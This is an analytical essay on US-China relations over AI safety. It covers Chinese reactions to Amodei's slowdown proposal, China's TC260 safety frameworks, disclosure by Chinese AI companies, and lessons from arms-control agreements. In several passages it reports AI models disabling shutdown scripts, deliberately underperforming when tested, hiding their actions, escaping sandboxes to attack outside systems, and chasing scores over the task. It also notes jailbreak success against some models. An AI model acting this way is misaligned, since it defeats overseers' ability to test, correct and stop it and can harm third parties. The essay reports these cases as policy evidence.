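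Amodei had already told ChinaTalk that he still worried about a race, most of all if the two countries were neck and neck, because each would then have every reason to press on. He explained his emphasis on chips in a letter of 27 July. *Anthropic propõe restrição à venda de chips à China* (2026) reports that he wrote that China makes too few chips to build better models than the United States, and that distillation lets it get better models than its chips would normally allow. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 the same day. Others in the American industry were accusing Anthropic of turning the Trump administration against open models, and Amodei denied wanting to ban them, according to *Dario Amodei Says He's Not Against Open Models* (2026).

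Anthropic's *2028* paper had set out the whole strategy on 14 May, while Trump was in Beijing. Anthropic wrote that the United States and its allies might "lock in a 12-24 month lead" if they closed the loopholes in the chip rules and stopped distillation. Democracies could then set the rules for AI and would have more leverage over Beijing on trade and AI governance. The company supported safety talks with Chinese experts, and thought they would go best "when the US maintains a large capabilities advantage".

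### The replies

The *Global Times*, a tabloid owned by the Party newspaper *People's Daily*, responded in an editorial the next day. It called the essay a "Cold War playbook" that was "packed with containment provisions targeting China", ABC News reported. The editorial singled out the chip ban, the action against distillation and the protection of model weights, and accused Amodei of wanting to "strangle" Chinese AI before negotiating a slowdown, according to ABC Color's *Medio oficial chino acusa a EE. UU* (2026). It also argued that excluding China would raise "risks of loss of control in global AI development", in the translation quoted in Laurie Chen's Reuters article *China state newspaper blasts Anthropics calls to slow AI*.

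Asked about the essay on 14 September, foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that "fearmongering, confrontation and vicious competition" would only disrupt global AI governance, and that all parties should work together. He did not discuss a slowdown in those remarks.

Reports differ on what the commerce ministry was responding to. Stan wrote that the ministry had called Amodei's essay "further proof that the US is pursuing technological hegemony in AI". The Associated Press story carried by ABC News mentioned only the ministry's reply to the distillation advisory. If Stan is right, a Chinese ministry treated an American businessman's essay as evidence of US government policy, which is much more surprising than a reply to an advisory from three US agencies.

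A longer *Global Times* article, which People's Daily Online republished, gave the views of three Chinese experts. Xiang Ligang, a telecoms commentator, found it contradictory to ask for China's cooperation while trying to slow China down. Liu Shaoshan, who directs research on AI for robots at an institute in Shenzhen and once worked with Amodei, said that when people think a company's technology will decide the fate of nations, the company becomes "strategic infrastructure" and its valuation rises. Xiao Qian, vice dean of an AI governance institute at Tsinghua, thought Amodei wanted to protect Anthropic from cheaper Chinese open models.

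*China Daily*, another state newspaper, called the essay a "self-serving bid for profit", according to the Trivium China Podcast, produced by a consultancy on Chinese policy.

Lizzi Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute described China's difficulty more neutrally to the Associated Press. If the United States wants China to cooperate on frontier safety while restricting its access to frontier chips, she asked, "what exactly does that cooperation look like?" In his essay, Amodei offers China a safer world and perhaps a slower American competitor, but he does not offer to relax any of the controls in return.

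### Facts that support the Chinese reading

The *Global Times* described the order of events in Amodei's plan fairly. He and his company said they wanted the United States to extend its lead before making any serious bargain with China. American officials also often talk about the lead. On the day of the advisory, Bessent ruled out a pause "because the Chinese won't pause", according to the Center for American Progress, a think tank close to the Democrats.

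Some American analysts also expect a slowdown to preserve the present ranking, as China fears. ChinaTalk's article concludes that the United States could probably slow down without losing its lead, even if China promised nothing. Chinese laboratories learn from each new American model, so if American companies held their models back for six months, the Chinese would lose about six months of new material. Each further step in ability also takes several times more computing power, which China lacks. Peter Salib, a law professor, expects Beijing to make the same calculation. His *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026) argues that China will not accept a deal that leaves it permanently second.

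This analysis also weakens Amodei's case for combining the two policies. If a slowdown in the United States also slows China, six months of caution shortens the American lead by less than six months, and American laboratories need less help from chip controls than his rule implies.

On 13 September, the day after the essay appeared, Trump dismissed calls to slow down, the half of the plan that might have appealed to China. The chip measures had much better prospects because they extended an existing policy. In May Anthropic had complained that US law covered the sale of chips but not remote access to them, and on 16 November the Commerce Department restricted remote access. There is no evidence that Amodei's essay caused this, and officials had been discussing the gap for years. But a Chinese official who predicted in September that the US would adopt the chip restrictions and not the slowdown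 was right by mid-November.

The worry about examiners also has some basis. Anthropic's paper cites a test by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation in which a DeepSeek model complied with 94% of plainly malicious requests when testers used a common jailbreaking method, compared with 8% for the American models tested. Anthropic, which competes with DeepSeek, used the American agency's finding to argue for restricting Chinese companies. The DeepSeek figure could still be correct, and Chinese researchers can check it using the published weights. They can't easily check the 8% figure because the leading American models are closed.

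### Facts that count against it

Someone who wanted only to contain China would have little reason to propose that American companies go first. Anthropic accepted outside evaluators without asking China for anything, and the speed limits in the second step would apply to companies in democracies. Amodei kept this order after Beijing replied. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he outlined an American law requiring risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and speed limits on AI systems that improve themselves. He also welcomed the new channel between Washington and Beijing for AI incidents. He did not change the part that China disliked, repeating that the United States should coordinate with China "while also holding the line on export controls".

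Anthropic also does not speak for Washington. The Pentagon had blacklisted the company, and a court upheld the blacklisting less than two weeks after the Chinese replies. Trump called the efforts to slow AI a "SICK conspiracy". The people with power over the chip rules mostly opposed safety rules, and they had never needed a safety argument for the chip controls, which rest on military grounds.

Qi's (2026) *US AI 'slow down vs no moratorium' is not real conflict*, a report of 16 September in the state-run *Global Times*, cited Chinese experts who thought that the Americans who wanted to slow down and those who refused shared the aim of containing China. There is some truth in this, since both groups want the United States to stay ahead. But if slowing down and speeding up are both containment, no American policy on the pace of AI could be evidence against the theory. Only a change in the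 chip rules could, and Washington loosened those in January before tightening them again in November.

Western critics have attacked the essay, and Chinese state media quote some of them. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow and preparing to sell shares to the public. *Dario Amodei Anoints Himself U.S. Secretary of State and Ambassador to China* (Shultz, 2026) accuses him of agitating for an AI Cold War, much as the *Global Times* had. Bauschard, who agrees that the United States can't simply stop, warned that an overwhelming American lead could make China think it was running out of time and tempt it to act first, for example against Taiwan. So Americans are less united behind containment than the Chinese reading implies.

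Leavy (2026), in *Anthropic's AI slowdown plan is a gift to China*, read the same essay in the opposite way. He focused on the limits on American companies, while the *Global Times* focused on the chip restrictions. Each worried about the part that would hurt its own side and gave little credit for the part that would hurt the other.

Some Americans have also suggested terms that China would help to write. The Center for American Progress proposed that the two governments jointly define what kind of threat from frontier AI would justify slowing down.

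Many Chinese scientists share American companies' stated fear of losing control of AI. In May 2024 Andrew Yao of Tsinghua, a winner of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, joined Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio in warning in *Science* that humans could irreversibly lose control of AI. Thorbecke reported that Concordia AI, a research group that follows AI safety in China, found that the monthly number of Chinese papers on frontier AI safety rose by about 60% between June 2025 and April 2026. Fudan University published an account of an earlier Anthropic proposal for a coordinated pause, explaining that the pause would give researchers and institutions time to adapt and that one laboratory stopping alone would achieve much less.

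These scientists' warnings make it hard to claim that the West invented the danger as a pretext, but they don't settle whether the proposed terms are fair to China. Someone can believe that AI might escape human control and still think that a particular plan to prevent this would be unfair to China. On the podcast, Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China said that Beijing takes the risk seriously but won't accept the premise that China's own progress is the problem.

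### Suspicion and the wish to catch up

Beijing may also object because it wants to catch up, and it would then object even if the Americans were honest. A country that is behind benefits from open access to chips and models, and from rules that leave it free to use them. China's argument that distillation is normal, and that banning it is unfair trade, is what one would expect from a government whose companies depend on it. China's attachment to open weights also looks self-interested. According to the Trivium podcast, about 70% of the modified models on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing AI models, now start from a Chinese one. Schaefer sees open weights as a geopolitical position for China.

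China's domestic safety practice is better evidence of Beijing's motives. If Beijing objected only to American authorship, it could demand the same openness about dangerous capabilities under Chinese rules, with Chinese examiners. Concordia found that only five of China's ten leading developers had published safety results with any release over the past year. Wanting these companies to move fast would explain why Beijing leaves them so much freedom better than fear of American examiners would. However, China's safety frameworks ask for more than companies have published.

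The wish to catch up explains the reaction to Amodei less well. A government that cared only about closing the gap should have been pleased that the head of a leading American laboratory asked his competitors to slow down, and it could have praised that half of the essay while rejecting the other. Chinese state media attacked the whole essay. They may have thought the slowdown would never happen, or that the chip limits would hurt China more than the slowdown would help it. They may also have stopped believing offers of American restraint after four years of export controls, as one would expect if they were acting from suspicion.

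Both motives are probably at work, and they reinforce each other. China's interest in catching up gives it a reason to look for hostile intent, and American policy supplies examples. Lim (2026), in *China is ready to address AI risks, just not on US terms*, concluded that Beijing wants an equal role when countries set standards, which a government with either motive would want.

China's response to Dong's proposal would be better evidence of its main motive than any speech. If China mainly fears biased examiners, it should be willing to open its laboratories to tests that both countries had designed. If it mainly wants time to catch up, it would find reasons to refuse those tests too. The United States could find out by making the offer, but it would have to open its own laboratories on the same terms.

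## How Washington reads China's AI safety frameworks

Since 2023 China has published its own AI safety proposals, and many people in Washington trust them about as little as Beijing trusts Amodei's. Some American officials think China wants to write the world's AI rules and win over poorer countries. Others think the proposals use safety to justify political control, or expect Chinese diplomats to turn any talks into a protest about chips. But some researchers think Beijing worries about many of the same dangers as Americans and ranks them differently.

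### The Chinese texts

Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, at a Beijing summit for the Belt and Road infrastructure programme. In it, the Chinese government supported UN discussions about an international institution to govern AI and called for people to stay in control of the technology. It also declared that all countries have an equal right to develop AI, and opposed disrupting the AI supply chain through monopolies and coercive measures. This last point was clearly aimed at the chip controls the United States had introduced a year earlier.

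China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan in July 2025, three days after Trump published his own AI plan. The Chinese plan's safety proposals were detailed, but it was unclear how anyone would carry them out, according to Concordia AI's *Special Edition*. The same week, Premier Li Qiang proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization. Twenty-nine countries signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, including Russia, Belarus, Serbia, Cuba, Brazil, Venezuela, ten African countries and twelve Asian ones, according to AsiaOne's *29 countries sign agreement to establish global AI co-operation body* (2026). Foreign Minister Wang Yi signed for China. *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, describes the organisation as an independent body that follows the purposes of the UN Charter.

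China's most detailed text on the dangers of AI is the AI Safety Governance Framework, which the standards committee TC260 writes under the guidance of the country's internet regulator. Version 1.0, published in 2024, had little more than a sentence on AI that might copy itself, seek power and try to take control from humans. In version 2.0, a year later, the committee made preventing loss of control one of its principles. It also warned that criminals could use open-source models to train malicious ones. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) considered this warning a significant development, although the only remedy the committee proposed was to assess the problem more thoroughly.

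TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework 3.0* (2026) came out on 14 September, ten days before Xi's visit to the White House, though the timing may mean little because the earlier versions also appeared in September. By then TC260 could draw on industry reports of what models had done, though it named no company. Some models, when told to shut down, had altered or disabled the shutdown script and kept working. Others had noticed they were being tested and had deliberately performed worse or hidden what they did. Models trying to raise their test scores had also broken out of closed environments and attacked real systems outside. OpenAI's models had done this in July, when they broke into Hugging Face. TC260 added that AI was starting to improve itself, and that people should watch whether its speed and direction would escape their control.

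In the same list of risks, TC260 wrote that certain countries were using export controls to cut off chips, software and tools. It had made a similar complaint in version 1.0. The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and it fits a secure supply of chips at least as well as it fits model behaviour, though English readers may find it odd to see chip sales listed next to models that refuse to shut down. The complaint is less principled than it sounds, since by late October 2026 China had AI export controls of its own, which Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China* analysed that month.

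All three versions of the framework are guidance, so a company that ignores it breaks no law. When version 2.0 came out, Geopolitechs' *China Releases Upgraded AI Safety Governance Framework to Tackle Emerging AI Risks* said that the internet regulator was in no hurry to add binding rules after the 2023 rules on generative AI, and that it kept its influence through TC260's yearly updates.

### The contest for rules and the Global South

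In a section of Trump's 2025 AI plan headed "Counter Chinese Influence in International Governance Bodies", the White House complained that Chinese companies had tried to shape standards for facial recognition and surveillance. Vice-President JD Vance had warned governments at a summit in Paris that February, without naming China, that partnering with authoritarian regimes meant "chaining your nation to an authoritarian master".

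Some analysts in allied countries agree. In *AI Under Heaven—01*, a newsletter of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, Alex Colville called the yearly AI conference in Shanghai a "shopfront" where China shows foreigners its products and its ideas about governance. At the 2026 conference Xi promised 5,000 training opportunities for developing countries, as well as centres for applying AI, to be run with the African Union, the Arab League and CELAC, a bloc of Latin American and Caribbean states. China already has such a centre for South-East Asia, in Malaysia. Colville wrote that it displays Chinese AI products and standards and gives the Chinese government a place to lobby behind closed doors.

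This is good evidence that China wants influence, and the membership of its new organisation suggests where it expects to gain it. But it is weak evidence that China doesn't care about safety, because a government can sell its products abroad and still fear accidents with them. The Trump administration also wants other countries to adopt American AI and standards, and said so in the same 2025 plan. The harder question for Beijing is whether the new organisation will ever require anything of Chinese companies.

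### Safety and political control

Americans who see China's safety language as a cover for censorship can find examples in the framework. TC260 warned that attackers might slip instructions into a model's input to make it produce "unlawful information", which in China includes calls to subvert the state. Rules on companion chatbots that took effect in July 2026 forbid romanticising suicide and manipulating children, but also content that endangers national security. The chatbots must not encourage "unsafe behaviours" in minors, a term that Colville noted can include support for independent journalism in Chinese regulations.

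Trump's AI Action Plan told the Center for AI Standards and Innovation to check Chinese models for Communist Party talking points and censorship. In September 2025 the centre reported that DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many misleading Party narratives as the American models it tested. It also found that agents built on DeepSeek's most secure model were 12 times more likely to follow malicious instructions than agents built on the American models.

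Critics find that combination damning. In 2025 researchers at the China Media Project, which studies Chinese media, used a simple, years-old trick to get instructions for making drugs, poisons and explosives from DeepSeek and Alibaba's Qwen. OpenAI had blocked the trick long before, and it closed the researchers' accounts after one attempt. The project's *Can China Be Trusted to Lead on AI Safety?* asked why a country so fixated on regulating AI was behind on something so basic. An obvious answer is that Chinese regulators had focused on political speech.

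That was probably true of 2025, but it does not explain version 3.0 of the framework, in which TC260 warns about models that deliberately underperform in tests or rewrite their shutdown scripts. These behaviors don't threaten censorship in particular, so warning about them doesn't help the censors. The companies' safeguards are also weak because anyone who downloads an open-weight model can remove its refusals, which TC260 listed as a risk of open models. For closed models, it listed the risk that the developer alone designs the safeguards and outsiders can hardly audit them.

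### Geneva, May 2024

People who expect Beijing to use AI talks to complain about chips usually cite the first official meeting, held in Geneva in May 2024.

Tarun Chhabra, who handled technology on Biden's National Security Council, and Seth Center, the State Department's acting envoy for emerging technology, led the American side. Yang Tao, the head of the Chinese foreign ministry's department for North America and Oceania, led the Chinese side, which included officials from the science and industry ministries, the state planning commission and the internet regulator.

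The Americans wanted to explain how they assessed AI risks, hear how China did so, and object to Chinese uses of AI that they thought threatened US security. Before the meeting, American officials told reporters that Washington's technology restrictions were not negotiable. The Chinese wanted the restrictions lifted and the United Nations to be the main channel for governing AI.

Each government then published its own account, calling the discussion constructive. The White House said it had raised the misuse of AI, "including by the PRC". The Chinese government said it had taken a stern position on American restrictions and suppression in AI. So each side brought a grievance that the other would not bargain over, and they never agreed on a shared list of dangers.

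In 2026, a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, a discussion published by the Asia Society, summarized the critics' view that Beijing has a long record of dissembling in military and arms-control talks and would use this dialogue as "a performative cover to raise objections about export controls". The contributor granted that the critics might be right, and noted that foreign ministry bureaucrats, rather than technical experts, had led the Chinese delegation in Geneva. Yang, who led it, was a foreign ministry official, but a security official and a diplomat led the American delegation, and the Chinese delegation included technical ministries. The Chinese could also answer that the Americans had announced before the meeting that they would not negotiate on the subject Beijing cared about most.

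Relations on AI were better in those months than the Geneva statements suggest. In March 2024 China co-sponsored an American resolution on safe AI at the UN General Assembly, and in July the United States co-sponsored a Chinese one on helping poorer countries build up their AI. After Jake Sullivan visited Beijing in August, both governments indicated that a second round of talks was likely, according to Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #17*. It did not take place while Biden was in office. Biden and Xi made their statement on nuclear weapons in Lima that November, six months after Geneva, but neither government has said whether the talks led to it.

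The official dialogue then stopped until 2026. China started a separate AI dialogue with Britain in May 2025, according to ZDNet Korea's *말로만 끝내지 않는 中…AI 안전 논문 폭증에 연구그룹 '3배' 늘었다*. Raising Nvidia's chip sales with Britain would have achieved little, since Washington decides where Nvidia may sell. Chips were therefore presumably not Beijing's only reason for wanting to talk, although another may have been to be seen talking.

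Events in November 2026 were a better test of whether Beijing cared about AI talks only as a way to fight the chip rules. New American limits on remote access to chips gave it a good excuse to suspend the talks, but three days later Xi asked Trump for closer coordination against AI risks. This is evidence against the critics' view but doesn't refute it, because the request was easy to make and China's published account of the AI discussion was only one line long.

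### What Chinese companies publish

Zhipu, also known as Z.ai, was the only Chinese company among the original signatories of the Frontier AI Safety Commitments in Seoul. Its chief executive, Zhang Peng, said there that safety might not be the most urgent issue but was extremely important. Signatories were supposed to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit of February 2025. AI Frontiers' *Is China Serious About AI Safety?* reports that more than half a year after that deadline, none of the Chinese signatories had kept the promises, and describes compliance elsewhere as "patchy".

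In December 2024, 17 companies, including Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent, signed a domestic pledge to set up safety teams, attack their own models to find weaknesses, and protect data better. The July 2025 renewal added slightly more on frontier risks, but DeepSeek was missing from the signatories. However, the South China Morning Post reported in September 2025, citing an unnamed source, that DeepSeek had tested its models for the ability to copy themselves and to hack, but had not published the results.

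Three counts of what Chinese developers publish look inconsistent at first.

| Count | What it covers | With published safety results |
|---|---|---|
| Concordia AI, 2025 | 13 leading developers | 3 developers |
| Concordia AI, 2026 | 10 leading developers, over the past year | 5 developers |
| SemiAnalysis, 2026 | 857 models from 9 developers, 2021 to September 2026 | 31 models (3.6%) |

Concordia counted a company if it had published safety results with any release. SemiAnalysis, an American research firm, counted every model, so a company that reported on its main model but released dozens of variants without a report would do well in Concordia's count and badly in SemiAnalysis's. Only nine of the 857 models had results at or before launch, according to The Indian Express' *China AI developers publish safety tests for just 3.6% of model releases*. SemiAnalysis also found that no major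 Chinese developer had released a frontier text model with published tests for all three of hacking, biological weapons and loss of control. Its report had no comparable figure for American companies, and none of the counts cover tests that companies kept private.

Concordia's count rose from three to five, although the two figures are not quite comparable because it looked at fewer companies the second time. In 2025 it found no published results on biological and chemical weapons or loss of control. Research grew faster than disclosure. Within a year, Chinese institutions went from publishing about 11 papers a month on frontier AI safety to 26 a month. Concordia found a further 60% rise by April 2026, which would bring the figure to roughly 40 if it kept its definition. Concordia works with Chinese laboratories and would like foreigners to take Chinese safety research seriously, but its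 figures on disclosure do not reflect well on the companies.

The state-backed Shanghai AI Laboratory produced the best Chinese counterpart to American companies' safety frameworks. In July 2025 it published a risk-management framework with Concordia, along with tests of existing models. The framework set "red lines" that no model should cross and "yellow lines" that serve as early warnings, and the tests covered deception, self-copying, hacking and help with weapons. ChinaTalk's *China's AI Safety Money Problem* points out that the laboratory's director, Zhou Bowen, also chairs the TC260 working group on AI safety standards. He is probably the Chinese official best placed to turn such tests into a national standard.

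Members of the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA) describe it as China's version of the government AI safety institutes in Britain and the United States. It is a network of institutions such as Tsinghua University, and ChinaTalk reported that it has no staff or budget of its own. *How Some of China's Top AI Thinkers Built Their Own AI Safety Institute* (Singer, Elmgren and Guest, 2025) found that it mainly represents China abroad and shows few signs of testing models, although some of its member institutions do test them. Its relationship to the government is unclear. Its Chinese name puts "development" before "safety" and calls it a research network. These facts give some support to Americans who suspect that it is a diplomatic front. However, its leading figures include Andrew Yao, who warned about models that deceive people long before the Chinese government did.

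Company practice changed quickly in the autumn of 2026. Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Tencent had published an 81-page report on its Hy4 model with outside tests of frontier risks, a first for a major Chinese company. DeepSeek had hired an outside party to assess whether its V4 Pro could escape human control. Moonshot had reduced the hacking ability of Kimi K3.1 Pro, Zhipu had reviewed the security of GLM 5.3 before releasing its weights in stages, and Alibaba had kept its strongest model closed. Alibaba and Moonshot may also have had commercial reasons, but a test for escape seems unlikely to help DeepSeek's sales.

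Chinese AI companies still publish little bad news about their models. Colville reports in *If Chinese AI Goes Rogue, Expect Opacity* that Z.ai built a public ledger of software flaws found by GLM-5.3, then removed it and said that future findings would go through state databases. Chinese companies must report serious cybersecurity incidents to the authorities but need not tell the public. They have acknowledged in technical papers that agents exploited network access and crashed internal systems, but none of the papers describes an agent breaking out of a properly secured environment or harming anyone outside. Perhaps no Chinese agent has done so, but OpenAI's models have, and Colville argues that all current models share the underlying fault, a tendency to pursue a high score instead of doing the task.

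The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026), from an American group that campaigns on AI risk, found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had all published fuller safety frameworks than their Chinese counterparts. But it judged that the American frameworks had "weak teeth", because some lacked numerical thresholds, independent audits or a clear statement of who decides. Even if a Chinese company copied them faithfully, an outside government would still be unsure what the company would do.

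### Real concern, different priorities

Kyle Chan, an American specialist on Chinese technology policy, thinks Washington misreads China by expecting it to fear what Americans fear. *China is scared of AI* (Chan, 2026) argues that Chinese companies have less computing power and progress more slowly, so they believe AI is a long way from rapidly improving itself. Chinese policymakers seem to agree. They worry more about deepfakes of leaders, chatbots that say the wrong thing about Taiwan, and unrest that could threaten the Party.

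Chan says two other dangers have received special attention. One is hacking, particularly after Anthropic announced Mythos and an American security company used AI to build an experimental tool that could take over WeChat accounts. The other is AI that escapes human control, since Chinese state media widely covered the attack on Hugging Face. He concludes that the two countries could cooperate against such threats but China has little reason to join a slowdown.

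The Chinese record suggests that safety is more than a pretext. Concordia AI's *AI Safety in China #24* reports that in 2025 a major state-affiliated think tank accepted that very advanced AI could escape control, but ranked the problem as a medium-to-low priority because it seemed unlikely to happen soon. If the ranking had been meant to impress foreigners, it would probably have been higher. The view that the risk is real but not urgent also explains why Guo Jiakun, a day after accusing Americans of fearmongering, called for stronger safeguards to stop AI "getting out of control", as ETV Bharat's *China Backs Global AI Governance Amid Tech Leaders' Warnings* (2026) reported. Concordia's founder, Brian Tse, told CNA's *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* that Chinese and American experts largely agree on the risks but differ over "how risks are framed and prioritised".

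The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian group that wants an international halt to the development of superhuman AI, is more hopeful. Its *Promising Signals on AI Governance from China* (2026) collects official statements going back years. In 2023 China's UN ambassador told the Security Council that mankind must be able to "press the stop button at critical moments". In January 2025 Vice-Premier Ding Xuexiang compared reckless competition in AI to a "gray rhino", an obvious danger that people ignore. Speeches are easy to make, and MIRI looked for encouraging ones because a halt would need China's participation. But Chinese officials were saying this when Chinese laboratories were far behind and still say it now that they are close, so the statements are not just a recent tactic for the summits.

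Singer and colleagues take a middle view. They think the experts who built CnAISDA are sincerely worried about catastrophe, while the government backed it mainly to gain a seat in international discussions. ChinaTalk adds that lack of money is one reason China does less than its experts would like. Chinese law makes it hard for domestic or foreign donors to fund independent groups, so the state has to lead. ChinaTalk estimates that Western donors give $250 million to $600 million a year to AI safety, and says independent work in China has "basically no money". Americans would therefore be wrong to judge how much each country cares about safety by counting its safety organisations.

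### Observations that would separate the explanations

Chinese officials have announced plans for legislation covering the whole life cycle of AI, Thorbecke reported. The most useful provision to look for would be a requirement that companies test powerful models they use only internally. Censorship could not explain such a rule, because the public would have no access to those models. If the law covers only chatbot output to users, the Americans who see China's safety rules as political control will have been mostly right about Beijing's priorities, regardless of TC260's guidance.

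Unfavourable results would also be informative, because a government or company that only wanted a good reputation would publish only the tests its models passed. If DeepSeek published an outside finding that V4 Pro could evade control, or if Beijing used the new incident channel to tell Washington about an escape from a Chinese laboratory, China's concern about safety would be hard to dismiss. The absence of such reports would prove less, because American companies also have reasons to hide these problems, and nobody can yet tell whether a laboratory that reports none is safe.

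The two governments still have to decide what counts as an AI incident, which will test whether China will settle a small issue while the chip export controls stay in place. Critics cite Geneva as evidence that China ties AI safety talks to chip access. Their argument would be weaker if China agreed to a definition without asking for Nvidia processors in return, and stronger if it made the definition depend on chip sales, although the same negotiators already handle both the AI dialogue and the trade talks.

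The World AI Cooperation Organization could weaken the suspicion that China only wants customers by requiring Chinese suppliers to submit their models to tests before selling them to member countries. China would then be accepting a limit on its own companies in exchange for influence. If the organization spends its first years on training courses and product displays, Washington's suspicion will look reasonable. In either case, Chinese leaders may fear losing control of AI but prefer to deal with that risk at home.

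## What past agreements taught each side about compliance

Officials and scholars in both countries cite past agreements to support their suspicions. Americans usually point to agreements that the other party broke in secret, while Chinese officials point to agreements that the United States openly left.

### The Soviet germ programme

The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in April 1972, bans making and storing germ weapons but gives nobody the right to inspect. A country that suspects another of cheating can complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. The United States had ended its own germ weapons programme in 1969. The Soviet government signed the convention, then secretly expanded its programme. It created Biopreparat, which developed weapons under cover of a civilian drug industry, and by the 1980s tens of thousands of people worked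 on the weapons.

In April 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American intelligence agencies suspected the plant, but several prominent American scientists still found the meat story plausible in 1988. Most doubt ended only after Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and President Boris Yeltsin admitted the biological weapons programme in 1992.

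The Biological Weapons Convention supports the American fear better than any other case, although the violator was the Soviet Union, not China. The Soviet Union, a closed state, ran a huge weapons program for almost twenty years using equipment that also has civilian uses, and even a fatal accident didn't expose it. Because the treaty had no inspections, the United States also got no credit for its own compliance. Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's deputy director, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too, until he toured their old weapons sites in late 1991 and found them abandoned.

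Later talks on adding inspections to the Biological Weapons Convention failed partly over commercial secrets and export controls, according to War on the Rocks, and Washington rejected the draft in 2001. In its 2025 white paper *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era*, China's government said it wants a binding protocol with effective verification. That position carried little risk for Beijing while Washington was opposed. But in September 2025, Trump told the United Nations that he wanted to use AI to verify compliance with the convention, so China may have to decide what verification it would accept.

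### The 2015 hacking agreement

On 25 September 2015 Barack Obama and Xi Jinping agreed that neither government would steal trade secrets by hacking, or knowingly support such theft, to give its companies an advantage. The agreement did not cover ordinary spying. The year before, American prosecutors had charged five PLA officers with hacking US companies, and just before the summit the Obama administration was preparing sanctions.

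Early evidence on compliance was mixed. In October 2015 the security company CrowdStrike said that hackers linked to the Chinese government had tried to break into seven of its technology and pharmaceutical customers, starting the day after the agreement. But in June 2016 FireEye, another security company, reported that break-ins by the Chinese groups it tracked had fallen by about 90% in two years.

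Experts disagree about why the break-ins fell. The fall began in mid-2014, more than a year before the agreement, so the agreement can't explain all of it. The indictments and the threat of sanctions may have contributed more. Xi was also reorganising the PLA, partly to stop officers from hacking for private profit. Or the hacking may have passed from easily detected military units to more careful hackers at the Ministry of State Security, in which case FireEye would have counted fewer break-ins because it saw fewer.

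In November 2018 Rob Joyce of the National Security Agency said that China was violating the 2015 agreement against hacking for commercial gain. A month later American prosecutors charged two Chinese men with working with the Ministry of State Security to steal from more than 45 technology companies. China denied the accusation. The two countries were in a trade war by then, so Beijing may have decided that it had less to lose from American anger and resumed the theft, or it may never have stopped.

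The 2015 U.S.-China cyber agreement probably reduced theft for a year or two, while the threat of sanctions was fresh. It included no method for counting intrusions, and it banned only theft meant to benefit companies, so a hacker could copy a jet engine's design for the air force but not for an aircraft company.

### The alleged test of June 2020

Thomas DiNanno, the US under secretary of state for arms control, told the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva on 6 February 2026 that China had secretly tested a nuclear weapon on 22 June 2020. He accused the PLA of hiding its tests by "decoupling", which means setting off a bomb in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock (Conference on Disarmament, *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation*, 2026). Liang (2026) reported in *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* that this was the first time Washington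 had directly accused China of violating the 1996 test-ban treaty.

The treaty's monitoring organisation runs a worldwide network of sensors. Its head, Robert Floyd, first said that the network had detected nothing on that day with the characteristics of a nuclear test, according to JIIA's *Allegations of a Chinese Nuclear Test* (2026). Eleven days later, he said the network had recorded two very small tremors 12 seconds apart (CTBTO, 2026). The network can reliably identify explosions of about 500 tonnes of TNT or more, and these events were far smaller, so the organisation couldn't tell what had caused them. The Norwegian seismology foundation NORSAR found a signal that could fit an explosion or an earthquake, and said it could neither confirm nor refute the charge.

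A US official, Christopher Yeaw, put the blast at about 10 tonnes and said that China had hidden part of its force, Infobae reported. Liang cites a 2012 American study which found that decoupling, or muffling, a test in rock can shrink its apparent yield by a factor of 20 to 40. If 10 tonnes was the apparent yield, the real one could have been 200 to 400 tonnes, about the size that DiNanno said China was preparing for. According to the same study, though, a tester could not be sure how well the muffling would work.

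China called the accusation groundless and a pretext for American testing. The timing gives the pretext claim some support. Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would resume tests, and TWZ noted that the State Department's April 2025 compliance report had not mentioned any such Chinese test. No other government had confirmed the charge by mid-February, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish institute PISM. Yeaw complained that China had refused to allow seismic stations near its test site and had delayed certifying others for about two decades. *An example of regional seismicity recovery on June 22, 2020* (Kitov, 2026) says the event may have been too small for the network to detect, the analysts may have missed it, or it may never have happened.

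The test-ban treaty provides for further checks that could help resolve such a dispute, but nobody can use them until the treaty enters into force. That requires nine more ratifications, including those of the United States and China. Both have signed but not ratified the treaty, so each has helped block checks that might support its side of the dispute.

China also had a reason to cheat. Wu Riqiang, a professor at Tsinghua University, wrote in *Why Isn't China Interested in Nuclear Risk Reduction?* (2025) that the United States had carried out 1,050 nuclear tests by 1996 and China 45, so the test ban held China's warheads at a low technical level. China had accepted a freeze that preserved a rival's lead, like the unfavourable freeze in the toy example. This motive makes the American charge more plausible but doesn't prove it.

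### Agreements the United States left

The Chinese white paper says that "a certain country" has undermined arms control by withdrawing from agreements. It names two, the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty and the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty.

The ABM Treaty of 1972 limited missile defences so that neither Washington nor Moscow could hope to attack first and block the retaliation. George W. Bush gave six months' notice in December 2001 and withdrew the United States in June 2002 because he wanted defences against countries such as North Korea. China was not a party, but it had more to fear from American defences than Russia did because its arsenal was much smaller.

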